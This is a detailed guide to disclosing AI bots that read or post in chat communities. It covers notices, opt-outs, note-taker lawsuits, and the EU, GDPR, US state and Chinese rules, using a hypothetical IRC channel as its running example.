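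| Nickname containing "bot" | Everyone | Usually stays | None after the first choice | Low |
| Real-name field or cloak | People who use /whois, and some others for a cloak | Lost | A minute for the real name, a request for the cloak | Moderate, because staff can check it at any time |
| Voice | Everyone whose program shows the symbol | Often lost | One command by an operator | Moderate, because operators can add it themselves, but only to bots they know about |
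| Reply to !botlist | Whoever is in the channel when somebody asks | Stays only in logs of the reply | A little code, once | Low, because silence looks the same as a person's |
| Bot mode | People whose programs show it, and anyone who uses /whois | Lost | One command on connecting | Low at first, but on Libera.Chat a bot can't drop it while in a channel |
| Reddit's [App] label | Reddit users, possibly only on the profile | Lost | Registration | Moderate, because Reddit also looks for unregistered bots |
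| Label on Discord, Slack or X | Everyone on the platform, on X mainly on the profile | Lost | None, for accounts that developers create as bots | High for those accounts, none for software that uses a person's account |
| Mastodon or Bluesky label | Mainly people who open the profile | Lost | One tick box or a little code | Low |
| Note by a human author | Everyone who reads the message | Stays, unless somebody deletes it | A few words every time | Very low |

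## Ways to tell people that an AI is reading

If a model only reads, it has no messages that an administrator could mark with a prefix. The people whose words it read may find out weeks later, when somebody mentions a summary, or may never find out.

A silent bot has a nickname in the member list, but people often don't look there. For *Bot Among Us* (2026), Chou, Wang and colleagues surveyed 374 people who had come across bots in group chats, mostly on WhatsApp and Discord. Fewer than half always or usually checked for bots when they joined a group. Some saw no need because bots tend to greet newcomers or reply at once, but silent bots do neither. Only 41.7% knew which messages bots on their platform could read, and a common mistake was to assume that a bot sees only what it needs for its job. Everyone surveyed had already noticed a bot, so other users probably know less.

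Telling people that an AI is reading affects what they expect to write, and perhaps what they do write. After the researchers explained what bots could read, 68.4% said they would avoid controversial topics in a group that had one. A notice can therefore limit what a group discusses. It is most useful before people write, because someone who would have kept an illness private can't take back a message about it once a model has read it.

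### What happens to a message after a model reads it

Suppose Ana runs digestbot, which reads #mailhelp all day and puts a summary on the project's wiki each night. It never posts in the channel. Priya writes that she will be slow to reply this week because her doctor has changed her medication. Her line can end up in several places:

- Unless Ana runs the model on her own computer, digestbot sends the line to the company that supplies it. The terms that OpenClaw (2026), the project behind the agent software, published for its own Discord bots name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that receive message text.
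- The bot usually keeps a copy, so that it can refer back to earlier conversation. OpenClaw keeps this history until it no longer needs it or somebody asks for deletion. On platforms where people can delete messages, a bot may still hold what they deleted, which many Telegram users in the survey didn't realise. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) adds that investigators may be able to obtain such records.
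- The summary may repeat the line, or turn it into "Priya is seriously ill", for anyone who opens the wiki. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants built for one person can draw sensitive conclusions about people who never used them. They can also mistake somebody else's words for their user's.
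- The company may train new models on the text, depending on its terms.

Training is the hardest of these to undo. According to Project Liberty's *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used*, Stanford researchers found in 2025 that six leading AI companies trained on users' chats by default. That finding covers the companies' own chatbots, and the terms for software like digestbot may differ. But a member who pastes a day of #mailhelp into an ordinary chatbot for a summary is using the kind of service the researchers studied.

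### Why Libera.Chat treats reading as public logging

Libera Chat counts all use of language models on its network as public logging, because nobody can verify where a model sends the text it reads.

The network's older logging rules on permission, notice and removal then apply to models too. The policy moonmoon published also requires permission before anyone collects the text. Read literally, it bars a member from giving a model five years of existing private chat logs, even if an operator agrees today. That is sensible, since the people who wrote those messages had no warning and some have left.

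One objection is that a summary only one member sees isn't a publication. If a member runs a small model on a laptop with no internet connection, reads the summary and deletes it, none of the conversation leaves the laptop. IRC programs have long saved private logs on members' own disks, and those logs don't count as public under Libera.Chat's logging rule.

However, Priya can't tell this laptop from one that forwards every line. If the rule exempted local models, anybody could claim the exemption, including members who wrongly believe their translation feature works offline. Refusing the exemption burdens only honest members, because nobody can detect secret users either way. That burden is small, though, and a named operator could reduce it by writing "Members may use AI summaries that run on their own computers" in the topic, which would both give standing permission and tell everyone.

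Software can also reduce how much personal information leaves the channel. In *GroupGPT* (2026), a small model rewrites each message to remove personal details before a larger model processes it. Priya's message might become "a member will be slow to reply this week". In a channel with ten regulars, that could still identify her, and she would have to trust the administrator that the filter was on.

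### A topic and an entry message for a reading bot

A useful notice covers what is reading, for what purpose, where the text goes, who runs it and how to opt out. The topic for #mailhelp could be:

```
AI reads this channel: digestbot, run by ana, sends it to ModelCo to write a daily summary. Opt out: /msg digestbot optout | Help with the mail program
```

The notice comes first because many chat programs cut off a long topic at the edge of the window. ModelCo stands for whichever company supplies the model. An operator sets the topic with /topic and the entry message with /msg ChanServ set #mailhelp entrymsg, followed by the text:

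```
An AI reads #mailhelp. digestbot sends what you write to ModelCo, which keeps it for 30 days, and puts a summary on the project wiki each night for people who missed the day. Ana runs it: /msg ana to ask questions or have text removed. To leave your messages out: /msg digestbot optout. Lines that start with [off] are never sent.
```

This is about 330 characters long, so it fits in one IRC message. The 30 days are invented, and Ana would have to copy the real period from the company's terms and check it again when the terms change. Libera.Chat's policy requires only that the topic or entry message disclose that language models may be present. "AI may be present" would comply, but Priya wouldn't learn from it where her line about the medication goes.

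On other platforms, a bot's greeting may serve as the entry message. Telegram lets bots send a message in a group chat that only one member can see, and suggests this for welcome messages, so the notice needn't clutter the chat.

The bot's nickname in the member list and the voice symbol beside it can help show people that an AI is reading. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an assistant for video meetings that appears in the list of participants under its own name and also has a video tile showing its current state, so that it is "never a hidden listener".

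Ana should also announce digestbot in the channel before it starts. Chat programs print a line when a bot joins, but many people hide these lines, and in a busy channel they scroll past all day.

### People the notice doesn't reach

Some people stay connected for months, so a member who joined in March won't see an entry message that Ana sets up in June. They may also miss the new topic, which appears as a single line in the channel, perhaps while they are asleep. Some people connect through a bouncer, a program that stays online for them and may receive the entry message when nobody is there to read it.

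Announcing the bot several times on different days helps. Ana could also solve most of the problem in code. Because a bot can see who joins the channel, digestbot could skip messages from everyone who was there before the notice went up until they rejoin or opt in. The early summaries would be incomplete, which seems acceptable.

Other people join properly but never read the topic or the entry message. A newcomer whose mail has stopped working at three in the morning will ask for help before reading either. For them, digestbot could send the notice privately when they first speak and leave that first message out of its digest.

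Bridges make it harder to notify people and to let them opt out. Suppose a bridge connects #mailhelp to a Discord channel and represents everybody there through one IRC connection. The bridge received the entry message when it connected, but the people on Discord never saw it. They can't easily opt out because they all appear to digestbot under one nickname, so one person's request would exclude either everyone on Discord or nobody. In its FAQ, Libera Chat already asks people who run bridges to consider telling users that their words may be visible to people who aren't represented in the channel. The same notice could mention the model. Until it does, digestbot should ignore lines that come through the bridge.

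No notice can reach people who are only mentioned. If Priya writes about her brother's illness, he can't opt out, so his privacy depends on digestbot's instructions to leave health and family matters out of the summary.

### Opting out, and reading less in the first place

How well an opt-out command protects people depends on where the software applies it. If digestbot drops Priya's lines before sending anything to ModelCo, the company never gets them, but she gains very little if the bot sends everything and only leaves her name out of the summary. Other people's replies can also reveal information about her. When Ana answers "Priya: sorry to hear about the medication", a filter on Priya's own lines won't catch it, so the bot should also skip lines addressed to somebody who has opted out.

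The [off] marker is one way to allow unlogged comments, and it takes very little code. But people have to remember it before they write, so it helps to add a command that deletes their last message from the bot's storage, though this can't delete any copy ModelCo already has.

All of these methods require members to trust the administrator, but they need less trust where the platform itself withholds messages from bots. *Bots can Snoop* (Chou, Lin et al., 2024) studied a Discord bot, without a language model, that posted links to tutorials when somebody typed a command starting with ?go. Only 580 of the 246,685 messages in its group (0.24%) were such commands, but the bot could read them all, including an email address that somebody had pasted by accident. In January 2022 it switched to a type of command that Discord delivers separately, so it no longer needed access to the other messages.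 A bot that summarises conversations needs to read all the messages, but one that answers questions often doesn't.

The two papers by Chou's group describe how much an ordinary bot could read on each platform in 2024. The IRC row is added for comparison:

| Platform | What a bot reads by default | When it reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Messages that mention it or use its commands | After Discord approves a request |
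| Telegram | Commands and replies meant for it | When its developer turns off "privacy mode" |
| Slack | Messages that mention it, under the newer permissions | Under the older permissions |
| LINE | Everything | Always |
| WhatsApp, Viber | No official group bots | When software uses a person's account |
| IRC | Everything said while it is in the channel | Always |

Default settings don't reliably show what a bot can read. Of 1,577 Telegram bots in the 2024 paper, 45.5% had privacy mode off. According to Telegram's documentation, a bot that becomes a group administrator receives all messages from people whatever its setting, so someone who promotes a bot to delete spam also lets it read the whole conversation, perhaps without realizing it.

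LogBot, a hobby project that publishes logs of IRC channels, gives a whole channel an unusually good way to opt out. An operator invites the bot to start logging, and kicking it out stops the logging and removes the public logs. Keeping the logs takes an email or a formal request, so an operator who is angry or in a hurry gets the more private result. Most reading software keeps what it has collected unless somebody writes to the company to have it deleted.

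### Agreement by taking part

People agree to OpenClaw's Discord terms, which took effect on 20 August 2026, by using one of the project's bots or just by taking part in a channel where one is present. Most of the bots receive only messages that mention them, unless a server operator lets them see the surrounding conversation. One bot, Rock Lobster, instead copies every message in the channels the operator has authorised into a searchable archive, and it sends no automated replies.

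The OpenClaw project's terms inform people better than most do. They describe what the bots collect, which companies receive it, where the project stores it and whom to contact. The terms are weaker on consent, because a person can agree by posting a message without having read them or noticed a bot that never speaks. The archive can also include messages written before the bot arrived, and posting those could not have counted as agreeing to it. Members who dislike Rock Lobster can leave the channel or ask for deletion, which the project may limit, but the terms offer no individual opt-out from future archiving. This matters less on the project's own server, where people presumably expect AI, than it would in a support group.

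Telegram's *Standard Bot Privacy Policy*, the default for bots whose developers haven't written their own, also treats continued use as acceptance, though people at least choose to use a bot.

The dispute over Zeitgeist, an app that summarises a person's social media feed, involved people who had not joined a channel with a bot. When its author, Laurie Voss, released it in March 2026, it sent posts from a user's feed to a model from Anthropic or GitHub Copilot. According to Phiffer, these at first included private messages and posts meant only for followers. After complaints, Voss filtered out private messages and let people opt out with a tag in their profile. A working group at social.coop, the cooperative server where Phiffer raised the matter, suspended Voss's account.

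Another member, Flancian, thought the suspension too heavy-handed. About 44 of the server's 1,400 active members followed Voss and would lose that connection, while any member could still use the app. Phiffer then asked whether, if Flancian signed in to Zeitgeist, Phiffer would have consented by not opting out. Flancian was unsure, but argued that readers had always been free to do what they liked with posts, including printing them out. Phiffer answered that giving a post to a language model has different implications for the post's author.

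Flancian is right that a server can't stop this, because anybody can copy a public post into a chatbot and the server can't reliably detect which app a reader uses. But someone who copies a post has chosen that post, whereas Zeitgeist sends a day's worth of posts from everybody the user follows. The profile tag also puts the work on the wrong people, because Phiffer has to learn that the app exists before opting out of it. A single tag that every app respected would help, although somebody would have to persuade the apps' developers to adopt it.

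Flancian also asked whether it would be enough to announce the plan to use Zeitgeist beforehand, and if so, how often. Announcing it seems the best available option. A line in Flancian's own profile, such as "I read my feed through an AI summary", would serve the same purpose as a channel topic, and people who objected could remove Flancian as a follower. In *should we plan some intentional discussion on llms*, members arranged a video discussion before trying to write a policy because their opinions differed so much.

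### Note-takers in meetings and workplace chat

The same argument has reached court over AI note-takers, which join or record video meetings and summarize them. Otter, one of the best known, appears as a visible participant. It typically asks the meeting's host for permission but by default doesn't ask anyone else (Michigan Public, 2025). Participants sued, alleging that Otter also trained its models on what they said. Otter answered that it was only a tool of the customer who invited it.

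In August 2026 a federal judge in California let the main claims against Otter go ahead because, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own purposes. The judge has not decided whether Otter did so. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by presenting it as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper. How a company uses the text matters in a chat channel too, so the notice should include it. A company that only returns a summary is close to being Ana's tool, while one that trains on the text is another listener with its own interests.

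Granola, another note-taker, captures sound on the user's own computer instead of sending a bot to the meeting, much as a translation feature reads a channel from inside one member's chat program. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify the others, but both are off by default. Turning them on by default would remove the company's main selling point, which suggests how much some customers value not having to tell anyone.

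The same law firm describes how Otter can spread into workplace chat. One employee's click may connect it to that person's calendar, email and chat, including messages from colleagues who had no choice in the matter. Revoking the access later doesn't delete what Otter has already captured. Some organisations have acted without waiting for the courts. UC Today reports that three American universities barred the note-taker Read AI from their meetings, and PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) describes corporate lawyers removing such bots before a meeting starts. In October, Bleicher and Landis (2026) wrote in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that people were still bringing new claims, including over assistants built into other products.

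People also forget that a note-taker is running. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, lost her job in a remote meeting in February 2025. Clifford Chance reports that the note-taker Fireflies kept transcribing after she left the call and sent her the transcript. In it, a former colleague hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for discrimination in August 2026.

Three regulars talking in #mailhelp late at night could forget digestbot just as easily, months after they read the topic. Ana could have it post one line a day, such as "[AI] I summarised 212 messages today", with directions to the summary. People who had missed every other notice might see that one. According to MoFo, a law firm, some note-taking tools let every participant pause the transcription, while others leave this to the host or subscriber. A !pause command would let any member of the channel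 pause the bot for an hour without having to explain why.

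## What the law requires

The participants who sued Otter relied on privacy laws that are older than language models. Lawmakers have since written rules about bots and AI, mostly with companies in mind. To see how these rules affect an ordinary community, suppose Ana lives in Lisbon and runs filterbot, the answering bot in #mailhelp, as a hobby. She wrote its code and pays ModelCo for the language model that writes its answers. Anyone in the world can enter the channel and ask it a question.

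### The European Union's duty to inform people

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of the disclosure rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and reach people by the time of their first interaction.

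This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date. Also in July, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

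Ana has this duty only if she is a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. Placing a system on the market involves commercial activity, so a hobby project doesn't qualify. But putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", and the definition doesn't mention commerce. Read literally, that makes Ana a provider. ModelCo probably isn't filterbot's provider, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and not explicitly to the models inside them.

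The Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, but only from the duties of a deployer (someone who uses an AI system under their own authority). The Commission's guidelines state that providers keep their duties, and that free and open-source systems must also comply with Article 50. Ana probably has the provider's duty because she built the bot herself. If she had connected a finished bot sold by a company, the company would be the provider and she would be exempt as a hobbyist.

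An authority might decide that lawmakers did not mean to cover someone like Ana. The Commission's examples of providers are companies and public bodies, and Article 50 has applied for only four months, so authorities and courts have had little time to test its limits. But Ana can comply by adding a few words to filterbot's replies, which is much easier than arguing about whether she is a provider.

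Living outside the EU wouldn't necessarily exempt her, because the Act also covers providers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. The Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use, but a volunteer in Canada whose channel has a dozen German regulars could hardly call their use unforeseeable.

### When an AI is obvious, and which notices are enough

The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. An assistant that only professional developers can use may qualify, but a bot open to the general public usually won't, because the public includes children and people who know little about AI. IRC regulars may guess that filterbot is an AI, but a newcomer with a broken spam filter may not, so Ana shouldn't rely on the exception.

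Providers can choose the form of the notice, but the Commission considers some forms not enough on their own. These include a mention in terms and conditions or documentation, a machine-readable mark that people can't see, a vague word such as "assistant", and a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

Several common methods on IRC would therefore not be enough:

- Many members never see bot mode or the real-name field.
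- The nickname filterbot could equally belong to a script that announces meetings.
- "AI may be present" in the topic satisfies Libera.Chat's private rules, but it doesn't tell anyone which nickname is the AI.
- A bare [LLM] prefix is doubtful, because it names only the technology.

A first reply that begins "[AI] filterbot is an AI, run by ana" would be much safer. One prominent notice per person is usually enough, according to the Commission, but filterbot would have to keep a record of whom it had already notified. Putting [AI] on every line as well makes that record unnecessary. It also informs people who read an answer in the logs. Article 50's duty to inform probably doesn't protect them, because they never interacted with the bot.

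Ana must also design filterbot to disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks. Instructions to the model don't guarantee this, as Diep found, so the marker on every line is a useful backup. The Commission would probably also expect periodic reminders in a channel for people with diabetes, because it considers them necessary where a bot gives health advice.

### Agents and experiments

For agents, the Commission goes further than the text of Article 50. It wants an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

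The AI that introduced itself in IndieWeb's chat arrived about two weeks after Article 50 took effect. Its disclosure was in the footer of a website, which would fall short of the Commission's standard if the Act covered whoever built the AI. But nobody in the community knew who that was, so a complaint would have had no obvious target.

The Zurich experiment took place in Switzerland before the duty applied. Even in an EU country today, a similar experiment might not break Article 50, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers don't need to disclose the AI in a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, and profiling like the Zurich team's would raise serious questions under both.

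### Text that a person posts with help from a model

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark that text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and to make a way of detecting the mark available. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The EU has a voluntary code of practice to help providers with marking and detection, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI.

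If Ana is a provider, this second duty is harder for her to meet. She could use a model whose maker already marks its text, though she would remain responsible for the result. A mark hidden in the choice of words is hard to detect in a few short lines of chat. Any program can find [AI] at the start of a line, but anyone can delete it, and the Act requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. The Act also considers cost, so a consistent prefix and a model with marked output may be all that an authority could reasonably expect from a volunteer.

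People who merely use a chatbot have no duty to mark its text. Article 50 wouldn't require Ana to label any of her five messages about the cache folder, from the one with corrected spelling to the answer she pasted unread. The newcomer wasn't interacting directly with an AI, since Ana posted the text herself. The chatbot's provider has to mark the drafted answers and any rewording that changes the meaning, as Ana's did, but not corrected grammar or translations. EU lawmakers thus distinguish between uses of AI in much the same way as many communities do, but they make the company responsible for the marking.

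People who use AI professionally must also disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics or public health, unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose bot posts unchecked summaries of council meetings in a public channel would have to label them. The rule doesn't apply to Ana, because she is a hobbyist and her subject isn't a matter of public interest.

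National authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Fines must be proportionate, so a fine for a hobby bot should be a tiny fraction of the maximum.

### Data protection and silent reading

Article 50 doesn't require anyone to announce digestbot, because the Commission doesn't count passive data collection as interaction. Digestbot's nightly summary is AI-generated text, so it probably needs a machine-readable mark, but that mark wouldn't warn Priya before she wrote about her medication.

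The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects her better. It covers information about identifiable people, which can include nicknames and messages, but exempts purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice interpreted that exemption narrowly in 2003, in a case about Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church. Lindqvist had put details about fellow volunteers on a web page, including that one had injured her foot. The court held that publishing information to an indefinite number of people wasn't a household activity, and that mentioning the foot injury meant disclosing health data.

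Ana is in a similar position, as a volunteer who publishes other people's words on a public wiki. She is probably responsible for digestbot as a "controller", the person who decides why and how to use the data. Because she lives in the EU, that responsibility also covers her use of American members' messages. A member who reads a translation or summary privately has a much better claim to the exemption.

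A controller has to tell people who it is, what it uses their data for and on what legal basis, who receives the data, whether the data leaves the EU, how long the controller keeps it, and what rights they have. Digestbot's entry message covers most of this, but it doesn't mention the legal basis, any transfer abroad, or the right to complain to an authority. Ana could put these on a wiki page and link to it from the message.

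Ana may not need everyone's consent, because she could instead rely on a "legitimate interest" in summarising the channel, as long as members' interests don't outweigh it. Members could then object. If she did rely on consent, their presence in the channel wouldn't be enough, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. OpenClaw's Discord terms, which treat taking part as agreement, are therefore a weak basis for archiving what people in Europe write.

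Health information has stricter protection. Ana might argue that Priya had clearly made her own medication public by mentioning it in an open channel. Ana couldn't say the same about the illness of Priya's brother, who wasn't there. Filtering out messages about health before ModelCo receives them would be safer than only leaving them out of the summary.

The EU may change some of these rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), negotiations on amendments to the GDPR were still going on when the changes to the AI Act became law.

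### California's bot law

California's law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower than Article 50. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, it bans using a bot to communicate with a person in California online only if somebody does all of the following:

1. They intend to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
2. They do so to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
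3. They want to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Filterbot doesn't break any of these rules even without a label, because it isn't selling anything or seeking votes. If it posed as a satisfied customer to sell a paid add-on, Ana could be liable unless she disclosed that it is a bot. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to.

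The law's ban can apply to bots in a small public channel. It covers bots "online", which Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines to include any public-facing website or digital application. The threshold of at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States is part of the definition of an "online platform", and the text doesn't limit the ban to platforms of that size.

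The law defines a bot as an account whose posts, or substantially all of them, are not the result of a person. Ana sometimes pastes in a chatbot's answer, but that wouldn't make her account a bot. The Zurich accounts, the most notorious case of hidden AI in a forum, might have qualified. But their comments probably weren't meant to sell anything or sway an election, so they would probably have been legal under this law. Free-speech objections to a broader law help explain why this one is narrow.

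The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) noted that the law doesn't let individuals sue, though the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under another law. In 2025 the Assembly passed a stronger bill. It would have required bots to disclose what they are before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The bill would presumably have required a label on Filterbot. A committee held it back that August.

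### Newer American state laws

Utah's 2024 law on AI, as amended in 2025, requires businesses dealing with consumers to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed professions must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk conversations, such as those about health or money. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to notify consumers when they use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Neither law covers a volunteer who sells nothing, but both could apply to a shop that runs a support bot in its own Discord server.

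California also passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025 (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*). The main one, in force since January 2026, applies even when nothing is being sold. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a person's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person could think they were talking to a human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

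Bots that give only technical assistance are exempt, which should cover filterbot. But a hobbyist might run a bot with an invented personality that remembers the regulars, asks about their week and comforts them when they are sad. Running the bot in a shared channel doesn't obviously put it outside this law. Of the state laws described here, this one is the most likely to affect a hobby community, and the people who run such bots may never have heard of it.

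### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI service providers must put visible labels on text that could confuse people and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated.

Unlike Article 50, the Chinese rules also put a duty on ordinary people. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, and nobody may maliciously remove or falsify a label. On a Chinese forum, Ana would have to declare and label the chatbot answer she pasted unread. These rules matter mainly to communities on services that operate in China.

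### What is left to the community

The table shows what each law would probably require in #mailhelp. It assumes that Ana runs both bots as a volunteer, and that the Chinese rules apply only if the channel is on a Chinese platform.

| Law | Filterbot answers questions | Digestbot reads silently | Ana pastes a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tell people that it is an AI, and mark its text | No notice about reading, but mark the summary | Nothing |
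| GDPR | Explain what happens to people's messages | The same, in advance | Probably nothing |
| California's bot law | Nothing, without a sale or an election | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's companion law | Nothing for technical help | Nothing | Nothing |
| Utah and Maine | Nothing, outside business | Nothing | Nothing |
| China | Label the answers | Label the published summary | Declare it |

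These duties fall mainly on whoever runs or uses the software. The Commission doesn't treat a service that only passes on other people's AI text as a deployer, so the operators of #mailhelp have no duty under Article 50 to label Ana's bot or search for hidden ones. The Commission strongly encourages such services to preserve labels, which would include keeping the [AI] marker when a bridge copies a message to Discord.

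Operators should be more careful about bots that read. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook for the data that the page collected about visitors. If the operators ask Ana to summarise the channel and they help decide what digestbot collects, they may share her duties under the GDPR. They should at least check that the notice is in place before letting the bot in.

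The community decides almost everything else. None of these laws requires the operators' permission before a bot joins, a prefix on every line, or a human companion in the channel, and none in Europe or the United States requires Ana to label a pasted answer. A community that wants any of these has to write its own rule and enforce it by removing people or bots. It can also refuse a bot that complies with every law in the table, because meeting the legal notice requirements doesn't give Ana a right to run filterbot in somebody else's channel.
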